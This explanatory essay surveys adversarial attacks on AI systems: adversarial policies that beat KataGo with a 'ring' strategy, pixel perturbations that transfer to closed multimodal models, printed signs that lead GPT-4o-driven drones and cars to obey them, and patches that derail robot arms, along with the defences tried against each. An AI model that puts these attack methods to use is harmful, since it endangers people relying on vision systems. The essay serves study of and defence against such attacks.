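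Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models. These filters removed the simple questions that every model answered reliably, which are presumably the great majority.

If one simple question in 100 were hard enough to pass the filter, and a model failed 3% of those and none of the others, it would fail 0.03% of all simple questions. Nobody knows what proportion would really pass, so the exam's scores can't be converted into everyday failure rates.

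The scores don't measure worst-case error either. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the filter used older models. Someone who searched for prompts that defeat GPT-6.2 Astra in particular would surely find more than 11. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a similar search. The company launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models.

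A system need not be defective to miss such questions, since people miss some of them too. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the final seed prompts right on a single attempt, even though the researchers had removed every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. The top five models were more accurate than that on the whole exam.

People and models make different mistakes, though. On the original, larger set of seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%), while the models had the opposite pattern. So a person checking a model's work would often notice when it misread a picture, but an opponent can look for systems whose output nobody checks.

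### How researchers beat a superhuman Go program

An exam with fixed questions can't measure how much an opponent gains by searching for the weaknesses of one particular system. The clearest evidence of this gain comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

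In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, the program also searches ahead by applying the network to positions that could follow. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

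KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters.

A normal Go program uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies when it searches ahead. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so its search could find moves that work against KataGo, even if a sensible human would easily answer them.

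The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost almost every game against the full program and learned little about how to win. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then changed KataGo's software so that it could not pass too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

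Researchers repeated the training against a repaired version of KataGo and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

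Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single scale of playing strength can rank all four.

### The ring

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the winning strategy. The adversary forms a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and eventually captures it, which decides the game.

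KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones, such as by capturing the small group inside the ring, which an amateur would find easy. But for most of the game, its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the stones. Image classifiers can be just as confident on inputs far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues showed with scaled-up noise.

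Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a ring. The early layers responded similarly to both, but from layer 26 onward, activity in a few channels differed sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. These channels seem to be connected with the weakness, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute.

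One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the project. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, all strong Go programs.

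The adversary itself transferred much less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so the other programs kept making moves it had not planned for. A low rate of automatic transfer can understate the danger, because a person who understands the idea may be able to adapt it to each opponent.

Go players had used KataGo to train and analyze games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. In years of normal use, experts had not found a weakness that an amateur can exploit once someone explains it.

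### Three defences and their new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against an updated version playing with only 32 visits. But after further training against updated versions, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, still by using rings.

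Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against each defended program, because an old attack shows only whether a defence works against an opponent who doesn't adapt.

They first attacked two later versions of KataGo, which had practised on ring positions for one year and for about a year and a half. For their second defence, they trained the 2022 version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play normally.

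The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a different design. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which starts from small neighbourhoods, learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

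The table shows how the new attackers did. The last column compares each attacker's training compute with the defended program's, counting the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
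| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It could normally take one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

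The defences worked well against known attacks. After the developer added examples of the two attacks on the December 2023 version, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days that had gone into KataGo by then. This produced the attacker that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version.

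The arms race had a similar outcome. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to usually beat each attacker it had trained against, but it lost to attackers that made rings of a slightly different size, position or interior shape. A human finds all these variations about equally easy to handle. The training also made KataGo weaker at normal Go, and the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against it. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so adding more rounds would take a lot of compute.

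The vision transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. Its compute figure of 467% looks high mainly because the transformer had relatively little training and the attacker started from the original adversary. The attacker's extra training took less compute than training the transformer. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, at about the level of top human players, so the result is better evidence about the cause of the vulnerability than about how robust a much stronger transformer would be.

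These defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. None of the attacks on KataGo in the table matched the original adversary, which won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits and most of them even at ten million.

### One flaw or endless flaws

According to a forum comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two errors that more training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new attacker, however many the developer fixes.

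The results so far fall between one deep gap and countless unrelated ones. Most successful attacks use some form of ring, which suggests a single gap, but training on many examples hasn't closed it, and researchers have also found the passing trick and the gift attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning from self-play is responsible for the weakness. A program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would reveal a mistake, because its opponent misjudges them in the same way.

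They also think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Producing that variety is difficult. Other possible remedies include training with a population of different opponents and letting a program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to Go. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned small games through self-play. In versions of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The attacks transferred between programs, and further training didn't help the programs recover. This comparison directly measures what an opponent gains by choosing,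 but the games are tiny, and removing a player's moves is a much greater power than making legal moves against it.

The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that training with new transformer models was going well. These models are newer than any network that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked, so the win rates above don't apply to them. But the earlier transformer was vulnerable too, so the change of design alone is little reason to expect that rings no longer work.

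### How far Go is a guide to multimodal models

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness. Go programs play far better than people, whereas multimodal models still make visual mistakes that people avoid. A Go player has at most 362 legal moves per turn, including passing, but an opponent can vary about 150,000 numbers in even a small colour picture. Go programs also train against an opponent who is trying to win, while most of a multimodal model's training examples come from people who weren't trying to deceive it. If robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it is probably harder elsewhere.

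This argument is persuasive about the general difficulty, but it doesn't show that multimodal models have a weakness as severe as the ring. If self-play caused that weakness, multimodal models may avoid it, because they learn from pictures and text by many millions of people, which are far more varied than one program's games against itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

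An attacker playing Go has a hundred moves or more to steer the program into a strange position, but someone who asks a model one question about one picture has no such opportunity. Attacking an AI agent that operates software over many steps is more like playing Go, because the agent's actions determine which screen it receives next and an opponent may control some of those screens.

Wang and colleagues' adversary could also lose as many training games as it needed, against a program that never changed. A company that runs a closed model can limit the number of questions, block suspicious accounts and fix failures as it finds them. These measures make an attack harder, though searching for failures may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations in which a game-playing program fails and doesn't require training an adversary.

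KataGo's extra search and a multimodal model's longer reasoning both depend on how a network interprets the board or picture. If that interpretation is consistently wrong, further steps may build on the mistake instead of correcting it. Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. Gemini 4 Carbon's extra reasoning had a similarly small effect on vision tasks, though the mechanisms may differ.

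The Go results are a counterexample to the general claim that a system becomes robust once its average performance is good enough. They can't be used to estimate how often an opponent would succeed against a given multimodal model. *Humanity's First Exam* provides more direct evidence that the leading models of late 2026 fail repeatedly on some inputs and share many of these failures, though its prompts came from a search against older models.

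If models that anyone can download fail on the same inputs as closed models, an opponent could run millions of trials on their own computer, where no company can limit or observe them, and then send only the successful pictures to a closed model. Kelly and colleagues' results don't settle whether downloadable models share these failures, because all 18 models in their main comparison came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

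## Attacks on systems that act on what they see

Images that an attacker alters using downloadable models often fool closed models too. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues made small changes to 1,000 photographs using only such models. Five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then described a different subject chosen in advance by the researchers 67% of the time.

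These photographs still look ordinary to people. An attacker can also do something openly strange that is unlike anything in the training data, such as somersaulting towards a security camera. That takes only a good guess about what is missing from the training data, whereas altering a photograph in this way takes a computer and at least one model to practise on. Misleading signs and printed patches are between the two in how obvious they are, because people can see them but may not recognise them as attacks.

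### Marines in a cardboard box

The best-known low-skill attack comes from a single anecdote in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA, a research agency of the US military, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held up a stripped fir tree.

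The Marines needed only one attempt, and no computer or access to the model. But they knew what the training data contained, because they had provided it. They evaded the system by no longer looking like the walking people it had learned to recognise.

The story is weak evidence about current systems. Scharre heard it from a DARPA official, and WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) retells it from Scharre's book, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither account gives the detection rate for people who walked up normally that day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. Training on billions of captioned pictures covers odd human behaviour much better than training on six days of people walking.

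The incentive to look for such gaps will probably grow. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre (2023) expects AI to make it harder for military forces to hide, which would increase the value of camouflage, deception and decoys.

### How tiny changes add up

A detector might fail on a somersaulting Marine because he looks very different from its training data. Changes too small for people to notice can also make a network fail, which is harder to explain. Researchers first attributed these failures to networks being too irregular. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions.

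A linear model multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = ε × m × n

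where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however large the picture is, but the total grows with n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Suppose the score is the lead of "dog" over "cat", the average weight is 0.01, and the picture has a lead of 3, which gives "dog" a probability of 95%. Changing every number by the smallest possible step can reduce the lead by

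0.0039 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

The lead falls to −2.9, and the probability of "dog" to about 5%. Each number contributed only about 0.00004 to the change.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical total is ε × m × √n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than the total an attacker can produce. A model can therefore cope well with grainy photographs, as the GLM-5.3 system did with moderate noise, and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

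For a neural network, the attacker calculates whether slightly raising each number in the input would increase or reduce the network's error, then changes every number in the direction that increases it. Changes no larger than the smallest step an image file can record made GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, misclassify a photograph. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to a quarter of the range from black to white. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

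The linear explanation is incomplete. Its simplest form assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The explanation can still hold across several regions if their slopes mostly point the same way. But it explains only how small changes can have a large effect, not which patterns in the picture the weights respond to.

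### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights respond to real patterns in the data that people happen not to notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

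so that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is also robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

average of [the smallest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

The shape of an ear is probably both useful and robust. A faint texture common in photographs of dogs may be useful but not robust, since a tiny change can reverse it. Training rewards a network for using either, because both help it get the right answer.

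To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly until a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

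On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the new network scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the normal pictures. In a harsher version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might become "cats". A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

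This also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up the same invisible patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns for one often works on the other. Among five network designs, the ones that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were the most vulnerable to attacks developed on the original network.

Researchers disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial inputs use no pattern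 in the data and instead exploit a weakness specific to one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such cases exist. A separately trained model is unlikely to have the same weakness, so an attacker without access to the target model has to rely on patterns that models share.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most attacks, training on more ordinary photographs won't solve the problem, because those photographs contain the fragile patterns and train a network to use them.

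### Attacking a closed model from outside

Jia and colleagues started with a photograph and a target picture of something else. They adjusted the photograph until several open models produced similar vectors for both pictures, and checked that this held under changes in brightness and colour. They limited the change in each pixel value to 16/255, about 6% of its range. They then asked a closed model to describe the adjusted photograph in a sentence. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged this description similar enough to the closed model's description of the target picture.

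| Model, August 2026 | Success (%) | Best earlier method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 71.3 |

The attacker needs a good graphics processor and several open models, but doesn't need the closed model's parameters or to run test queries on it beforehand. One upload is usually enough, and more uploads improve the odds.

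The standard for success is fairly loose, because the description only has to share the target's main subject. But one weak older attack scored only 0.1% on six slightly earlier closed models, so GPT-4o wasn't passing unrelated pictures. The changes are 16 times as large as those in the dog example, so a careful viewer might notice a faint texture. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

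Attacks succeed far more often when they are practised on several models instead of one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) raised their success rate from 6% to 44.5% against GPT-5.4, from 23% to 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and from 14% to 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash by using three open encoders instead of one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacked shopping agents with altered images, and its success rate against the older GPT-4o was 13% to 16% with one open model, 41% with two and 45% with four. Both results fit the idea of shared patterns, because the target is more likely to use a pattern that several other models use.

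An attacker can sometimes reuse the same change on many photographs. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that one such change worked against GPT-4o on 61.7% of new photographs.

Cleaning the picture before the model receives it helps only partly. Jia and colleagues tried six cleaning methods in a smaller test on six closed models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and the best method, a network trained to remove such changes, reduced it to 58.7%.

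### Signs that models obey

The attacks on photographs require control of the image file. Someone who wants to mislead a drone or a car usually controls only part of what its camera sees, and the camera adds noise. These conditions weaken attacks that use written words much less than attacks that use faint changes to pixels.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote "iPod" on a piece of paper and stuck it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP was trained to match web pictures with their captions, and the pictures often contain words that also appear in the captions, so it probably learned to rely heavily on text. In the largest test with real-world images, which covered 99 vision-language models, misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026).

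*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs against systems that control vehicles. In one simulated task, a drone had to land on an empty roof instead of a crowded one. In another, a drone had to find a police car, and the attacker had put text on a decoy. The third put a car at a crossing with pedestrians. The simulated tests used images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. The researchers also printed signs for a small robot car that was supposed to stop for an obstacle. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models made the decision the attacker wanted.

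| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign nearby | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

This attack takes more preparation than sticking a label on an apple. The attacker has to know the system's task and instructions, and query the same model many times beforehand to find wording and a design that work. In the landing task, signs with good wording but a plain design succeeded 25.5% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% when the researchers also optimised the design.

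The signs designed for several views still worked when the view changed. A landing sign designed for one image worked 84% of the time on that image but 48% on new images. The printed signs worked on the robot car from different positions, in good and poor light.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it had interpreted the scene correctly but gave the sign too much weight. In one case, it noted that the robot car might hit something if it moved forward, then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. GPT-4o also obeyed signs more often than InternVL did, which the researchers attribute to its better reading, so better reading alone does not protect a model. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and these rates may not apply to current ones.

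*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) presents a way to suppress the parts of CLIP that respond to misleading words. That makes sense for a model that names objects, but a driving model can't simply ignore text, because it has to read road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that was told to drive ahead but turned right because of an advertisement with an arrow. In another scene, the model ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. These individual cases don't give a failure rate, but they show that the model has to work out which text to act on.

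### Printed patches and robot arms

A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a camera's view. Unlike a sign, it needn't mean anything to people. Most of the recent tests target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements.

The largest measured effect on a real robot comes from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). An 18 cm patch in the workspace cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The arm used OpenVLA-7B, an open model that an attacker can download and study. The patch also faced the camera almost directly, which an attacker can't always arrange.

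*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured how much an attacker's success depends on access to the model. In simulated tasks, an adversarial patch caused failure every time when the attacker had full access to OpenVLA. Without that access, the failure rate was 86.0% with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. The robot also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so without full access, the adversarial pattern added about 40 to 47 percentage points to the failure rate of a harmless patch. In a demonstration, a real robot arm moved to the position the attacker had chosen when the patch came into view, and resumed its task when the patch was gone.

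The effect of an adversarial object depends on how many cameras can see it, and which ones. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested such an object on a robot with several cameras. The robot's success rate fell by 14% to 19% when one camera could see the object, and by 31% to 40% when three could. The cameras on the robot's wrists were more vulnerable than the one above it, probably because the model relies on them more.

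Patches can also transfer between robot models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made a real robot fail every trial in a demonstration with only a few trials, although the researchers had no access to the robot's model. The paper notes that real robots can be harder to disrupt than simulated ones, because their software smooths movements and can partly compensate for a bad decision. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a patch developed on one robot model transferred strongly in tests on five.

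### Commercial cars and documented attacks

An attack that works on a model in a laboratory may not work on a product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put stickers from earlier studies on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove four commercial car models past them. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. The exceptions were serious, though, because some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

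One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the sticker works 95% of the time, independently at each. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, because the car has to detect it only once. If the car has a 5% chance of detecting the fake at each of 20 independent moments, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

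The cars used specialised sign detectors instead of large multimodal models, so their 6.7% result can't be applied to a car that GPT-4o controls. But a drone or robot may also compare images over time or use other sensors, and a test of the model alone leaves that out.

All the successes described here come from tests by researchers or, in the Marines' case, by the military. None of these studies documents a criminal or an enemy using an altered photograph, a misleading sign or a patch against a system in normal use. Such attacks could still have happened unnoticed, since a car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker looks much like a car that misses one for any other reason.

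### What adversarial training buys

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training pictures to cause errors and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. They look for the parameters θ that minimise

average of [the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause]

The most damaging alterations change as the model does, so developers have to keep finding new ones to train on. In an early experiment with handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this training to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as the linear argument predicts.

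*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured how much the method helps a multimodal model. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small, old model, and gave the attacker full access to it. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of questions about images.

| Adversarial training | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
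|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 0 |
| Language model and connector only | 36.5 | 0 |
| Encoder, briefly | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder, on web-scale data | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Encoder on web-scale data, then language model and connector | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The best version answers 30% of the questions correctly, where the ordinary model answers none correctly, but it loses about five points on normal pictures. Each update also takes roughly four times as much computation, because the researchers first searched for a damaging change in three steps. Even then, an attacker can remove about two-fifths of the model's accuracy.

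Training the language model while leaving an ordinary encoder in place made things worse, which suggests that most of the damage occurs in the encoder. If the encoder's vectors already represent the wrong picture, the language model has little correct information to use.

Adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it takes much less computation than adversarial training. It raised the ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the adversarially trained models, even when the attacker knew in general terms about the noise. Malik and colleagues warn that it does not protect against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

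Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of change used in training. KataGo's defences similarly worked against known attacks but failed against new ones. Training on small pixel changes doesn't prepare a model for a misleading sign or a person under a box. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, also has limited coverage. Malik and colleagues used altered pictures to get models to produce toxic text.

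### Whether more reasoning helps

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. Longer reasoning would be a convenient defence because it requires no special training, but there were important exceptions.

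More reasoning does little to protect models against altered pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most reasoning OpenAI's researchers tested lowered the success rate of such attacks on a version of o1 with vision only from 46% to 39%. Yuan and colleagues found even less benefit in newer models. Switching on reasoning changed the success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. This is probably because the attack corrupts the image vectors before reasoning begins, and reasoning can't restore the lost information.

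McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. They tested this with 200 altered pictures and multiple-choice questions. The models either answered at once or first reasoned for up to 500 tokens. Reasoning raised an ordinary LLaVA model's score from 38.0% to 44.5%, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. It raised the score of a version with extensive adversarial training from 62.0% to 73.0%. Greater size did not substitute for that training in a harder version of the test, where Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 27.0% to 27.5%.

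With reasoning, the adversarially trained model scored 72.5% on the unaltered pictures, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary model. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably choose the ordinary model.

Reasoning can help more when the attack is a visible sign, because the image still contains evidence against what the sign says. GPT-4o had identified the danger of a collision before it followed the sign. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, a system that compared the text on a roof with the people visible there rejected the text and chose a safe place for a drone to land. This is only one example, and no similar check is available when the attack has changed what the model perceives.

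## Whether a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar

If an attack or an odd scene has left a model with the wrong image vectors, more reasoning won't recover what is missing. A system that detected the unfamiliar input could at least decline to answer or hand the case to a person instead of guessing, which researchers call abstention. To do this it needs a detector that gives every input a familiarity score and flags those below a threshold. Current detectors catch many obviously out-of-place inputs, but they often miss those that closely resemble familiar ones. When novel inputs are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

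### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. The system might accept a picture if the model gives "dog" a probability of 99%, and flag it if the highest probability is only 40%. But Hein and colleagues proved that networks can be very confident on inputs far from their training data. Confidence also won't flag a picture of a five-legged dog if the model is asked how many legs it has and gives "four" a high probability.

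Another approach measures how far a picture's internal vector lies from those of the training pictures. Suppose one number in the vector averages 10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 2. A picture with a value of 16 is then

(16 − 10) / 2 = 3

standard deviations from the average dog. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to a whole vector and allows for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. The detector flags a picture that is far from every known category. Similar methods work for text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple distance between vectors is highly effective in language models. But an input can be distant and still easy for a system that has the right rule, as the circular ripples in Rocha and colleagues' experiment showed.

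Detectors can also use an encoder such as CLIP to compare a picture with the names of the known categories and with a list of other names. If K is the total strength of the matches with known names and N is the total for the others, the score is

s(x) = K / (K + N)

Suppose a system has only the labels "dog" and "cat", and a picture of a wolf matches them with strengths 3 and 1. The system assigns "dog" a probability of 75%. Adding the label "wolf", which matches with strength 12, reduces the original labels' combined share to 4/16 = 25%, so the detector can flag the picture as unfamiliar.

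The method depends on having the right names in the list. MM-OOD, presented in *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), asks a multimodal model to suggest them. For each known category, it picks the most typical image, the one whose CLIP vector is closest to the category's average. It gives the model this image and asks for things that look similar but belong to a different group. The prompt includes a worked example that suggests a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda for a husky.

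This works badly when the novel pictures are very different from the familiar ones, because the model's suggestions stay too close to the image it received. For those cases, MM-OOD first sorts the known categories into broad groups and has the model suggest things outside them. An image generator draws the suggestion that is least like the known groups, and the model then proposes a final name on the basis of that drawing. CLIP compares each new picture with all the names, known and imagined, and softmax turns the matches into shares. The final score is

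S(x) = largest share for a known name − 0.25 × largest share for an imagined name

### How well the scores work

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the percentage of novel inputs it also accepts. This percentage is called FPR95, and lower is better. Random guessing would give 95%. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

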